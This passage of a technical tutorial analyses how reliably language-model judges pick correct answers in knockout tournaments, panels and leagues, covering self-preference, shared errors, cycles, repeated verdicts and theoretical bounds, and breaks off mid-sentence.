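A judge's accuracy can be far below one half when one of the two answers is its own. Chen, Wei and colleagues had each judge compare its own answer with answers from seven other models, without names and in both orders. When its own answer was wrong and the other was right, Qwen2.5-72B, the most accurate solver among the judges, still preferred its own 86% of the time on maths problems and 73% of the time on factual questions. So its accuracy on those pairs was at most 14% for maths and 27% for factual questions.

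The same judge was reliable on most maths pairs. When exactly one answer was right and the judge chose its own, it was correct about 97% of the time. This mixture of good and bad pairs is more extreme than the one in the table above. Reversing the judge's verdicts on the bad pairs would make it accurate there, but finding those pairs requires knowing when its own answer is wrong.

It is doubtful whether this is favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies of self-preference and added a control group of matched answers. The judges' uncertainty about the questions explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and half of the results lost statistical significance. The direction of the bias also varies between models. *UDA* (2025) reports that on one dataset, models rated their own answers anywhere from 38% lower to 90% higher than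 other judges did.

If one generator writes all the candidates, a judge's preference for that generator's work can't affect which one wins. The preference matters when the pool combines answers from several models, including the judge. A tournament with a single generator is still at risk if the judge mistakes a wrong answer for the right one.

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that every model preferred its own wrong answers less often on the maths and factual questions when it reasoned before giving a verdict. Models trained to reason at length did so least often. The relative improvement was smaller on factual questions, perhaps because reasoning helps a judge find a mistake in a derivation more than it helps it supply a missing fact.

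### Errors that judge and generator share

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a second set of 349 models, pairs agreed on 42% of their joint errors, compared with 13% by chance.

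To see how this affects a tournament, imagine a judge that solves the problem itself and picks the candidate that agrees with its answer, or tosses a coin if neither does. Let c be the probability that its own answer is right, and let a be the probability that a wrong answer of its own matches the incorrect candidate's. Its accuracy is then

q = c + (1 − c)(1 − a)/2,

which is below one half whenever c is less than a/(1 + a). With four options and random errors, a is 1/3, so the judge falls below chance only if it would get the question right less than 25% of the time. With a = 0.6, the limit rises to 37.5%. The 60% figure is an average over many models and questions, so this is only an illustration, but shared errors clearly widen the range of problems on which a judge does harm.

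The extreme case is a judge that is the same model as the generator and always makes the same mistake. Then a = 1 and c equals the correct share among the original candidates, so q = p_0. In the first round, the one-round rule becomes

p_1 = 3p_0² − 2p_0³,

which is exactly the probability that a majority of three independent attempts is correct. Such a judge improves the result where the generator is right more than half the time and worsens it everywhere else, as majority voting does at a lower cost. A real judge can do better than this by finding errors when it reads the two solutions together.

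Using a judge from another company helps little here too. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the four-option questions, sharing a company raised agreement on errors by only about two percentage points. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, even if different companies had built them. A stronger judge is still usually the better choice because it is wrong less often, but its remaining errors may be ones the generator also makes.

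### Persuasive wrong answers and late rounds

Some wrong solutions convince almost any judge. *SLMJury* (2026) analysed the errors its three best judges, all small models, made when marking single solutions as right or wrong. In about 60–65% of these errors, the judge accepted a wrong answer. On competition maths, the judges sometimes rejected correct solutions that used unusual notation or a non-standard derivation. A general tendency to accept would largely cancel out in a pairwise comparison, since it helps both solutions. But accuracy falls below one half when the judge compares a conventional-looking wrong solution with a correct but unusual one.

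A tournament makes persuasive incorrect solutions more common among the survivors. Suppose half of the solutions are correct and a tenth of the incorrect ones are persuasive. Correct solutions and persuasive incorrect ones both beat ordinary incorrect ones 80% of the time, but a correct solution loses to a persuasive incorrect one 60% of the time.

| Round | Persuasive share of incorrect candidates entering | Judge accuracy in mixed matches | Correct share after the round |
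|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 76% | 63.0% |
| 2 | 19% | 73% | 73.5% |
| 3 | 34% | 66% | 79.9% |
| 4 | 56% | 58% | 82.4% |
| 5 | 77% | 49% | 82.1% |

As with solutions A, B and C earlier, the ordinary wrong answers lose early, and the remaining opponents are hard for the judge to reject. The tournament stops improving at 16 candidates and eventually selects almost only wrong answers.

Late rounds are not always harder, because poorly explained correct solutions also tend to lose early. Accuracy falls if the best wrong answers are more convincing than the best right ones. Best-of-N eventually fails through a similar competition between extreme scores.

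### Cycles

All the failures so far can happen with a judge whose preferences form a consistent ranking. Cycles are a separate problem. If a judge always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a knockout among these three gives one of them a free pass to the final. If A sits out, B beats C and then loses to A. By symmetry, B or C also wins if it sits out, so the draw alone decides the result.

A cycle among three candidates also limits the judge's accuracy, and an evaluator can see this limit without labels. Each candidate in the cycle has one win and one loss. If exactly one is correct, it wins one of its two mixed matches and loses the other, and the same is true of a single incorrect candidate facing two correct ones. The judge's accuracy on the mixed pairs within a cycle is therefore exactly one half. If all three are correct or all three are incorrect, the cycle doesn't affect whether the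 winner is correct.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues measured how often judges contradict themselves in this way. They had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge responses from 20 models to the AlpacaEval instructions. The researchers had each judge compare each pair twice in each order, then they averaged the four probabilities and counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. Transitivity could fail through a cycle or through ties, for example when A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C. The table gives the percentage of instructions on which transitivity failed for four sets of three models, first with the tie rule and then without it.

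| Quality gaps (A–B, B–C) | GPT-4-Turbo, ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, large | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Large, small | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Small, large | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Small, small | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

Most of the failures involve ties, and true cycles are far rarer than the 25% that coin tosses would produce. GPT-4-Turbo had the most trouble when all three models were of similar quality, as is usual in a tournament between several attempts by one generator. With these similar models, 67 of its 68 failures were on instructions where at least one of the three verdicts depended on the order of the responses.

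Transitivity is a poor basis for choosing a judge or a prompt. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced few cycles, yet on more than 96% of instructions at least one of its three verdicts depended on the order of the responses. Xu, Ruis and colleagues suspect that averaging over both orders removed this position bias but left other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer responses, which produce a consistent ranking that has little to do with quality. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason first made its verdicts less dependent on order but raised the number of transitivity failures from 68 to 153.

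Results for more recent judges are similar. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested six small models as judges, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma-3-12B, on 200 school texts and 200 student essays. Every judge had a strict cycle rate of 0.0% on both sets, while between 4% and 29% of triples broke transitivity through ties. These texts probably differed more in quality than eight solutions to one maths problem would, so a tournament among such solutions may produce somewhat more cycles.

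*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that cycles can come from a mixture of rankings that are each consistent. Suppose a judge ranks candidates by rigour, clarity or brevity, each a third of the time, and these criteria give the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB respectively. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Telling the judge which criterion matters could remove such a cycle. In Xu, Ruis and colleagues' experiment, though, a checklist of criteria reduced the failures only from 68 to 64.

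With rates this low, cycles are a smaller danger than a consistent preference for wrong answers.

### Warning signs and what to do

Two of the four signs below require labelled problems. The other two can show that a judge is undecided, but not that it prefers wrong answers.

If accuracy on labelled problems peaks as N grows, the immediate response is to stop at the peak. Small declines are hard to confirm, though. With 100 problems and one tournament on each, the standard error is almost five percentage points, more than the fall from 71.6% to 67.7% in the first example. Finding the kinds of problem that cause the decline is more useful than stopping at the peak. In that example, a user who could recognise the bad half of the problems and pick a random candidate on those would get 79% with eight candidates instead of 71.6%. If a majority vote favours the correct answer on every problem,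 as it does here with p_0 = 0.6, voting without a judge would do better still.

The judge's accuracy can fall from round to round because more of the matches come from problems it judges less accurately, or because the tournament selects persuasive answers. In the first example, accuracy over all mixed matches drops from 65% in the first round to 60%, 51% and 44% in the next three, although it never changes on any single problem. The good half runs out of incorrect candidates, so most of the remaining mixed matches come from the bad half. Tracking accuracy on each problem separately distinguishes the two explanations.

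If persuasive answers are the cause, the user can run several small brackets instead of one large one. In the example with persuasive candidates, a single bracket of 64 selects a correct answer 80% of the time. Eight brackets of eight, followed by a majority vote among their winners, select a correct answer about 97% of the time, even if all the wrong answers agree. This works only if matching answers can be grouped and each small bracket is right more than half the time.

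If a judge's verdict flips with the order of the responses in a share f of mixed matches, its accuracy averaged over both orders is at most 1 − f/2, so a flip rate of 40% means an accuracy of at most 80%. Brocai and Becker argue that flips between texts of similar quality are normal and do little harm to a ranking. Across their 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on the pairs that people rated furthest apart correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.90. For consistency on all pairs, the correlation was 0.56 and not statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of the school-text pairs, yet its ranking agreed with the human one almost as well as the ranking from GPT-5.4-nano, which kept 78%.

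That argument applies less to choosing a right answer, since a mixed match matters however similar the two solutions look. When flips are common in mixed matches, a stronger judge or a prompt that asks for reasoning is worth trying before spending money on more candidates. If nearly every mixed match flips, the tournament is an expensive way to pick at random. A low flip rate doesn't guarantee that the judge is right, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the generator will choose the wrong answer in both orders.

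The last sign is a winner that changes with the bracket. The user can test for this by drawing a new bracket for the same candidates and reusing the stored verdict for any pair that has already met. A candidate that beats all the others wins every bracket, so a change of winner proves that no such candidate exists and that the stored verdicts contain a cycle. Without stored verdicts, ordinary noise can also change the winner. The change is harmless if both winners give the same final answer. If their answers differ, the user should compare every pair of leading candidates or treat the problem as unsolved.

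A user should increase N only while accuracy keeps rising on labelled problems of the same kind, and should stop using the tournament for any kind of problem on which the judge's late-round accuracy is not clearly above one half. Without labels, a small bracket limits the damage a bad judge can do. If each candidate has a 60% chance of being correct, a judge with an accuracy of 0.4 lowers the winner's chance of being correct by 15 percentage points with eight candidates and by 25 with 32.

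## Using repeated verdicts and panels of judges

If the judge is right only slightly more than half the time, a knockout tournament needs a very large bracket to be highly reliable. The alternative is to make each match more accurate by asking for several verdicts and going with the majority.

### Majority verdicts

Suppose each verdict on a mixed pair is right with probability q, independently of the others. The majority of three is right if all three verdicts are right, which has probability q³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3q²(1 − q). For q = 0.6 the total is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

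| Verdicts per match | q = 0.4 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0.352 | 0.500 | 0.648 | 0.896 |
| 5 | 0.317 | 0.500 | 0.683 | 0.942 |
| 15 | 0.213 | 0.500 | 0.787 | 0.996 |

More verdicts push accuracy away from one half in whichever direction it already lies. To see why, suppose the judge has given 2m − 1 verdicts and the user asks for two more. The new verdicts change the result only if one candidate leads by a single vote and both go against it. Let C be the number of ways to choose m verdicts out of 2m − 1. The correct candidate leads by one and then loses with probability C q^m (1 − q)^(m+1). It trails by one and then wins with probability C q^(m+1) (1 − q)^m. The net change in accuracy is therefore

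(2q − 1) · C · (q(1 − q))^m,

which is positive if q is above one half and negative if it is below. This is the core of Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, a larger jury is more likely to be right, and its accuracy tends to 100%. If each is right less than half the time, its accuracy tends to zero.

In the running example, with eight candidates and p_0 = 0.2, the judge with q = 0.6 selects a correct winner 30.7% of the time with one verdict per match, 36.5% with three and 40.9% with five. Three verdicts per match take 29 calls in total. A bracket of 16 with one verdict per match takes 31 calls and selects a correct winner 34.9% of the time, so repeating verdicts works slightly better here than adding candidates. For the judge with q = 0.4, going from one verdict to five lowers the winner's chance of being correct from 11.6%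 to 6.5%.

### Even numbers of verdicts

If a coin toss settles ties, an even number of verdicts is no more accurate than the odd number just below it. A fourth verdict, for example, matters only when it turns a 2–1 lead into a tie. A correct lead followed by a wrong verdict is as likely as an incorrect lead followed by a right one, because both consist of two right and two wrong verdicts. The coin toss reverses the leader in half of each, so the gains and losses in accuracy cancel. If each verdict is right with probability q = 0.6, two verdicts have an accuracy of 0.36 + 0.48/2 = 0.60, the same as one.

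An even number of verdicts lets each candidate appear first equally often. The earlier judge with a strong position bias picks a certain correct candidate 95% of the time when it comes first and 21% when it comes second. With three verdicts, the majority is right 93% of the time if the correct candidate comes first in two of them, and 35% if it comes first in only one. With two verdicts in each order, the majority is right 64% of the time. This is the average of the other two figures, so balancing doesn't improve accuracy on average, but it prevents a poorly chosen ordering rule from deciding matches.

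Chen and colleagues used four verdicts per match in most of their experiments. When they combined two judge models, each model gave two of the four.

### Theorem 2.3

Theorem 2.4 holds the number of verdicts per match fixed and increases N. Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem for increasing both. Let q be a lower limit, above one half, on the accuracy of a single verdict on any mixed pair. Theorem 2.3 then gives

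P(winner is incorrect) ≤ (1 − p_0)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ · exp(−2K(q − 1/2)²),

where ⌈log₂ N⌉ is the number of rounds. The proof has four steps.

1. All N candidates are incorrect with probability (1 − p_0)^N.
2. In a mixed match, the correct candidate can lose only if at most half of the K verdicts are right. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, puts the probability of this at no more than exp(−2K(q − 1/2)²).
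3. If there is a correct candidate, pick one and follow its path through the bracket to the final. If it meets an incorrect candidate, the result goes wrong with at most the probability in step 2. If it meets another correct candidate, a correct one advances whatever the judge says, and the path continues with the winner. There is at most one match per round on this path, so the probability of any error along it is at most ⌈log₂ N⌉ times the limit in step 2.
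4. Adding the probabilities from steps 1 and 3 gives the bound.

To keep the probability of failure below δ, it is enough to allow δ/2 for each term. This holds if

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / p_0 and K ≥ ln(2⌈log₂ N⌉/δ) / (2(q − 1/2)²).

For p_0 = 0.2, q = 0.7 and 95% success, the first formula gives 18.4, so N = 19. A bracket of 19 has five rounds, and the second formula gives 66.2, so K = 67. The tournament takes 19 calls to write the candidates and 67 × 18 = 1,206 to judge them, for a total of 1,225. With one verdict per match, the one-round rule gives a success rate of 94.4% for 1,024 candidates and 96.5% for 2,048, so reaching 95% with a full bracket takes 2,048 candidates and 4,095 calls.

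The difference grows quickly with the target success rate. For 99.9% success, the theorem requires 39 candidates and 118 verdicts per match, or 4,523 calls, while one verdict per match requires 524,288 candidates. The error in every match falls exponentially with the number of verdicts, but adding rounds with a fixed judge reduces the final error only as a power of N.

### Choosing N and K

The bound is loose. With 67 verdicts, a judge with q = 0.7 gets a mixed match wrong about 0.03% of the time, but Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.47%. The proof also counts only the survival of one correct candidate, although others may survive. The one-round rule gives exact figures if every mixed pair has the same accuracy. For p_0 = 0.2 and q = 0.7, these are the smallest odd values of K that reach 95%.

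| Candidates N | Verdicts per match K | Correct winner | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 21 | 95.2% | 331 |
| 32 | 9 | 96.2% | 311 |
| 64 | 5 | 95.8% | 379 |
| 256 | 3 | 97.7% | 1,021 |
| 2,048 | 1 | 96.5% | 4,095 |

The most efficient design takes about a quarter of the number of calls given by the theorem, and the designs in the first three rows take similar numbers of calls. An eight-candidate bracket can't reach 95% at any K, because all eight candidates are wrong 17% of the time. A sensible procedure is to choose N large enough that a correct candidate is almost certainly present, then increase K until the matches are reliable.

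Choosing K this way requires an estimate of q, and K is sensitive to that estimate. If q is 0.6 instead of 0.7, the theorem requires 265 verdicts per match instead of 67. Chen and colleagues say they also proved a theorem with K fixed because q is unknown.

Theorem 2.3 also applies to tasks made up of several subproblems that must all be solved. A generator that is right 20% of the time on each of ten subproblems gets all ten right in a single attempt about once in ten million. With a separate tournament for each subproblem, 30 candidates per tournament and 96 verdicts per match are enough for 95% success on the whole task. This takes about 28,000 calls, but the number of calls grows only a little faster than the number of subproblems.

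### Errors that persist when the judge is asked again

All these calculations assume that the verdicts are independent, but a judge may misunderstand a solution in the same way every time. Researchers who study sorting with unreliable comparisons treat this as a separate problem. Guan and Du cite a 2008 paper by Mark Braverman and Elchanan Mossel, *Noisy sorting without resampling*, on the case where repeating a wrong comparison always gives the same wrong result.

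In the extreme case, a judge is always right on 60% of mixed pairs and always wrong on the other 40%, so its average accuracy stays at 0.60 however many verdicts it gives. In a milder case, its accuracy is 0.8 on two thirds of pairs and 0.2 on the rest, which also averages 0.60. A majority vote then has an accuracy of 0.632 with three verdicts and 0.647 with five, compared with 0.648 and 0.683 if the verdicts were independent and each had an accuracy of 0.60. As the number of verdicts grows, accuracy tends to two thirds, the share of pairs on which the judge is right more than half the time.

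An evaluator can put an upper limit on the benefit of repetition without any labels. If a judge is right on a certain pair with probability a, above one half, unlimited repetition can raise its accuracy on that pair by at most 1 − a. Two verdicts on that pair disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), which is at least 1 − a. So repetition can't raise average accuracy by more than the rate at which two verdicts on the same pair disagree. For GPT-4o-mini, which reversed 8% of its verdicts in the experiment described earlier, the limit is eight percentage points if that rate also holds for mixed pairs. Asking the judge twice about a few dozen pairs is a cheap way to find out whether more verdicts are worth buying.

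### Different criteria instead of repeated questions

Guan and Du compared repetition with variety. They ran knockouts of eight solutions with three ways of deciding a match. One used a single verdict on which solution was better, another took the majority of five such verdicts, and the last was their usual vote among five criteria, such as domain knowledge or logical soundness. With GPT-5.2 as the generator and GPT-5-mini as the judge, the winner was correct this often:

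| Problems | One generic verdict | Five generic verdicts | Five criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 66.67% | 69.33% | 82.67% |
| HMMT | 27.96% | 31.18% | 39.78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10.33% | 11.00% | 15.00% |
| Legal chess moves | 59.33% | 61.67% | 70.00% |

On the 150 AIME problems, asking the judge the same question five times led to four more correct solutions than asking it once, and using five criteria led to another 20. The three methods ranked in the same order on all four datasets when Gemini 3.1 Pro generated the responses and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged them, but the gains from using criteria were smaller, at 2 to 6 points over five generic verdicts.

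In the chess results, repeating the generic verdict helped about as much as it would if the judge's errors were independent. GPT-5.2 gave a legal move in 57.3% of single attempts, and a knockout with one generic verdict raised this by only 2.0 points, so the generic judge was probably little better than chance. Five independent verdicts multiply a small advantage over chance by 15/8, which would turn a gain of 2.0 points into about 3.8. The actual gain was 4.3, though the gain from one verdict and the further gain from repetition are each only six or seven problems out of 300. These results suggest a different explanation from Guan and Du's, which is roughly that the generic judge's errors persisted across verdicts and that varied criteria made them independent.

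The vote among five criteria was right in 87.9% of mixed chess matches, which would require each prompt to be right at least about 73% of the time. Voting is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, and each specific prompt was probably better than the generic one. The specific prompts also told the judge how to work, such as by reasoning step by step or looking for mistakes. Running the best of them five times would separate the effect of variety from that of better instructions.

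Variety does seem to contribute, since accuracy fell on all five of Guan and Du's datasets when they removed criteria one at a time. Either explanation is a reason to rewrite the prompt before paying for repeated verdicts.

Different judge models also make some of the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a correlation of 0.42 between providers. At that correlation, the share of right verdicts in a panel of five varies as much as it would in a panel of 1.9 independent judges, and no panel, however large, is equivalent to more than about 2.4 independent judges.

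### Mixing models

A user can also draw both candidates and verdicts from several models. Chen and colleagues give an example with two models and two problems. On the first problem, model 1 writes a correct solution 20% of the time and has a judge accuracy of 0.7. On the second, it never writes a correct solution and judges at chance. Model 2 has the same figures with the problems swapped, so each model alone can solve only one problem. If each call goes to a randomly chosen model, the chance of writing a correct solution is p_0 = 0.1 and the judge accuracy is q = 0.6 on both problems, so a large enough tournament can solve both.

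However, the mixture can need a very large tournament to beat a single model. With 64 candidates and one verdict per match, the mixture succeeds 26% of the time on each problem. Model 1 alone succeeds 72% of the time on the first problem and never on the second, an average of 36%. The mixture doesn't overtake a single model until there are 4,096 candidates. With enough verdicts per match to make the judging nearly perfect, the mixture leads by 57% to 42% with only eight candidates. Mixing therefore works best with repeated verdicts.

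In Chen and colleagues' experiments on GPQA, a mixture of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 did better than either model alone as N grew. The mixture also had both an estimated accuracy above one half and at least one correct candidate on more problems.

Mixing can also undo the benefit of a good judge. If one model has an accuracy of 0.7 on a problem and the other 0.2, the mixture has 0.45. The first model alone would improve the result with every round, but the mixture makes it worse. A mixture improves the result only if its members' average accuracy on that problem is above the threshold.

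A panel can be worse than its best member even when every member is competent. Suppose three independent judges have accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. The majority is right if both weaker judges are right, which has probability 0.36, or if exactly one of them is right and the strong judge agrees, which has probability 0.48 × 0.8. The total is 0.744, which is lower than the strong judge's accuracy alone. A verdict from the strong judge multiplies the odds that its preferred response is better by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Two matching verdicts from the weaker judges multiply the odds by only 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so they should not be able to outvote the strong judge. Four matching verdicts from judges with accuracy 0.6 should be able to, since 1.5⁴ is about 5.1.

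### Estimating each judge's reliability without labels

To weight verdicts correctly, we need to know how reliable each judge is. Two methods from 2026 estimate that reliability from the verdicts alone by adding one number per judge to the Bradley-Terry model.

In BT-sigma, which Qian and colleagues developed, judge k prefers candidate i to candidate j with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)/σ_k)).

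The candidates' scores are the same for all judges, but each judge has its own σ_k. A small σ_k means that the judge responds strongly to differences in score. For a score gap of 1, a judge with σ_k = 0.5 prefers the better candidate 88% of the time, and one with σ_k = 2 does so 62% of the time. The program fits the scores and all the σ_k together, using the judges' stated probabilities as soft verdicts. Including σ_k weights each judge's disagreement with the fitted probabilities by 1/σ_k. Without it, the fit would give the same scores as averaging the judges' probabilities first.

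In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) use the same formula with γ_k in place of 1/σ_k, and fit it to ordinary verdicts. They prove that, if the model is correct, the estimates converge to the true values as the number of comparisons grows, and they derive confidence intervals for the scores.

### The sign of reliability

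As with a single judge, reversing the sign of every score and every γ_k does not change the probability of any verdict. Xu, Tan and colleagues' identifiability theorem determines the parameters except for this choice of sign, so they require every γ_k to be positive. Qian and colleagues likewise take a smaller σ_k to indicate a better judge, which makes sense only for positive values.

This assumption means that no judge on the panel systematically prefers worse answers. Xu, Tan and colleagues defend it by arguing that language models rarely behave like the adversarial workers that older crowdsourcing models had to allow for. But a judge can be wrong more than half the time on a certain problem without being adversarial. Suppose three judges on a panel of five prefer a persuasive wrong solution 80% of the time, and the other two prefer the correct one 80% of the time. A fit with positive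 weights will follow the three and give the other two almost no weight. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a consistent, biased majority from a correct minority.

If the fit allowed negative weights, it could at least show that the two groups of judges disagree, and only the overall sign of the weights would remain unknown. A few labelled pairs from the same problem could then determine that sign for all five judges at once.

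### Results of the two methods

Qian and colleagues tested BT-sigma with eight small open models as judges. They measured the rank correlation between the fitted ranking and human scores for summaries (SummEval) and conversational replies (Topical-Chat).

| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the judges' probabilities | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Soft Bradley-Terry, equal judges | 0.494 | 0.585 |
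| BT-sigma | 0.505 | 0.599 |
| Best single judge (Gemma-2-9B), soft Bradley-Terry | 0.504 | 0.594 |

Most of the improvement over averaging comes from the Bradley-Terry model, and the reliability weights add only 0.011 and 0.014. The weights made the ranking slightly worse on one of the four aspects of quality in each dataset. The eight judges together were barely better than Gemma-2-9B alone. When Qian and colleagues reduced Gemma's probabilities to plain wins and losses, Gemma alone reached 0.637 on Topical-Chat and clearly beat the whole panel. Someone without labels wouldn't know to choose Gemma, so the panel is still somewhat useful for reducing the risk of relying on a bad judge.

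The fitted weights also measure a judge's consistency better than its quality. Across the eight judges, 1/σ_k correlated with the share of candidate triples free of cycles at 0.90 on SummEval and 0.93 on Topical-Chat. It correlated less strongly with the judges' agreement with human scores, at 0.72 and 0.67.

Xu, Tan and colleagues used ten judges to rank 20 language models on Chatbot Arena data. When they weighted the judges, their ranking had a rank correlation of 0.996 with one based on human votes, compared with 0.970 when all judges counted equally. They highlight that weighting moved GPT-4 from third place to first, but the data don't establish whether GPT-4 or the runner-up, Claude-v1, was better. The two models scored 0.728 and 0.725, with confidence intervals more than 0.4 wide.

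The claim that weighting gives more precise scores also needs qualifying. The average confidence interval was 5% narrower with weights, but the scores covered a range about a third smaller, so the intervals were wider relative to that range. The simulations are more convincing evidence for weighting. When judges differed in reliability, the equal-weight model's 95% intervals contained the true score less than 95% of the time, and even less often with more data. The weighted model's intervals still contained it close to 95% of the time.

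Both methods need far more data than a single knockout provides. Qian and colleagues had each judge compare every pair of an article's 16 summaries in both orders, which is 240 comparisons, while a knockout with eight entrants gives each judge only seven. A user could estimate each judge's weight from many past problems and reuse it on a new one. But that weight would describe the judge's average reliability, so on a problem where a highly weighted judge's accuracy is below one half, that judge would mislead the panel the most.

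## Choosing between knockout, league and other formats

Additional verdicts can be used to judge each match several times or to give each candidate more opponents. With more opponents, one wrong verdict no longer eliminates a correct answer.

### How each format works

A knockout eliminates a candidate after one loss, and double elimination does so after two. In double elimination, candidates that lose once move to a second bracket, and the winner of that bracket meets the undefeated candidate in a final. If the undefeated candidate loses, the two play again, because each now has one loss.

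Swiss pairing keeps every candidate in for all log₂ N rounds, matching those with similar records each round, and the candidate with the best final record wins. A full league compares every pair, while a sampled league gives each candidate only a few random opponents. In both leagues, the candidate with the highest average win rate wins, though in a sampled league the user can instead fit Bradley-Terry scores to account for differences in opponents' strength.

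| Format | Matches | With 8 candidates | With 64 candidates | Sequential rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | N − 1 | 7 | 63 | log₂ N |
| Double elimination | 2N − 2 or 2N − 1 | 14 or 15 | 126 or 127 | 2 log₂ N, or one more |
| Swiss | (N/2) log₂ N | 12 | 192 | log₂ N |
| Sampled league, 4 opponents each | 2N | 16 | 128 | 1 |
| Full league | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 | 2,016 | 1 |

The figures for the sampled league are for a version in which each match counts for both candidates. In the version that Chen and colleagues analyse, each candidate draws its own K opponents and a match counts only for the candidate that drew it, so N candidates require NK comparisons. Eight candidates with K = 4 require 32 comparisons, more than a full league.

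The number of rounds determines how long the user waits. *OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of about 200 seconds per call for Gemini 3.1 Pro on programming problems. At that speed, the six rounds of a 64-response knockout take about 20 minutes, while a league takes a little over three minutes if all its matches run at once.

Swiss pairing with log₂ N rounds is a poor choice for picking one winner. With eight candidates and no draws, the seven matches between unbeaten candidates form an ordinary knockout, and its winner is the only candidate to finish with three wins. The other five matches help to rank the losers but can't change who wins.

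### What the extra matches are worth

Suppose that exactly one of eight candidates is correct, that the judge has the same accuracy q in every mixed match, and that it tosses a coin between two incorrect candidates. If verdicts are independent and the league breaks ties at random, the correct candidate wins this often:

| Format | Verdicts | q = 0.6 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | 21.6% | 51.2% |
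| Double elimination | 14 or 15 | 25.0% | 66.2% |
| Full league | 28 | 25.1% | 64.6% |
| Knockout, three verdicts per match | 21 | 27.2% | 71.9% |

In double elimination with q = 0.8, the correct candidate reaches the final undefeated 51.2% of the time. It then has two chances to win one match, so it wins 96% of those finals. These wins contribute 49 percentage points to its overall chance of winning the tournament. The other 17 points come from tournaments in which it loses once before the final and still wins.

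The league uses about twice as many matches as double elimination for roughly the same result. Of its 28 matches, 21 are between two incorrect candidates. These matches provide no information about the correct one, and they let a lucky incorrect candidate build up a high score. Working through the cases for four candidates shows that, under these assumptions, a six-match league picks a correct answer exactly as often as a three-match knockout, whatever q is and however many of the four are correct.

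A knockout with three verdicts per match performs best only because the verdicts are independent. If the judge always repeated its first verdict, the last row of the table would match the first. The league's figures would not change as long as errors on different pairs are independent, because each pair is judged only once. The small test described earlier, in which the judge sees a few dozen pairs twice, therefore also helps to choose a format. If the verdicts often change, that is a reason to repeat matches; otherwise there is more reason to add opponents.

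### The condition for a league to work

A league doesn't require the judge to be better than chance on every mixed pair. Let μ_y be the average win rate of solution y against solutions drawn at random from the generator. In Assumption 3.1, Chen and colleagues require that some correct solutions have a μ at least Δ higher than that of every incorrect solution, where Δ is positive. They call these solutions correct-and-strong, and the generator must write one with probability p_cs above zero. The assumption sets no lower limit on μ for other correct solutions.

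If there is only one kind of correct solution and one kind of incorrect solution, the difference in average win rate between them is q − 1/2, regardless of how common each is. A league, like a knockout, then favors correct solutions only if q is greater than one half.

Theorem 3.3 says that a league of N candidates with K comparisons each satisfies

P(winner is incorrect) ≤ (1 − p_cs)^N + 2N exp(−KΔ²/8) + 2N exp(−(N − 1)Δ²/8).

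The proof allows for three things that can go wrong.

1. With probability at most (1 − p_cs)^N, no candidate is correct-and-strong.
2. A candidate's measured win rate may differ from its expected win rate against the other N − 1 candidates, because it plays only K matches and the verdicts are noisy. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an error of Δ/4 or more to 2 exp(−KΔ²/8).
3. The other N − 1 candidates may be an unrepresentative sample of what the generator writes. The same inequality limits the probability that this shifts the expected win rate by Δ/4 or more to 2 exp(−(N − 1)Δ²/8).

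If every measured rate is within Δ/2 of its μ, a correct-and-strong candidate finishes above every incorrect one, because their true rates differ by at least Δ. Adding up the probability that each of the N candidates' measured rates falls outside this range gives the bound.

The bound is far too loose for choosing N. For p_cs = 0.2, Δ = 0.2 and 95% success, Chen and colleagues' sufficient values are 2,526 candidates with 2,525 comparisons each, or about 6.4 million comparisons. In a full league of 100 candidates, the standard error of a win rate is at most 0.05, a quarter of Δ, so a far smaller league would probably be enough. The theorem is useful for showing that halving Δ roughly quadruples the number of comparisons each candidate needs.

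The gap can be small even when the judge is good. Chen and colleagues give an example in which a correct solution A and an incorrect solution B each make up a share α of the generator's outputs, and both beat a third, incorrect solution C 90% of the time. If A beats B with probability q, the gap is Δ = 2α(q − 1/2). With α = 0.05 and q = 0.7, Δ is only 0.02. Nearly all of A's and B's matches are against C, and those matches don't help to separate them. A knockout removes most of the C candidates in its early rounds, so A and B meet more often later.

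### Two cases where the formats disagree

Two further examples from Chen and colleagues, both discussed earlier for the knockout, show that neither assumption implies the other. In each, the generator writes the only correct solution, A, with probability 0.2, and the incorrect solutions B and C with probabilities 0.2 and 0.6. When two identical solutions are compared, each wins half the time.

In Example C.3, A beats both B and C 60% of the time, so the judge is better than chance on every mixed pair. But B beats C 90% of the time. The average win rates are

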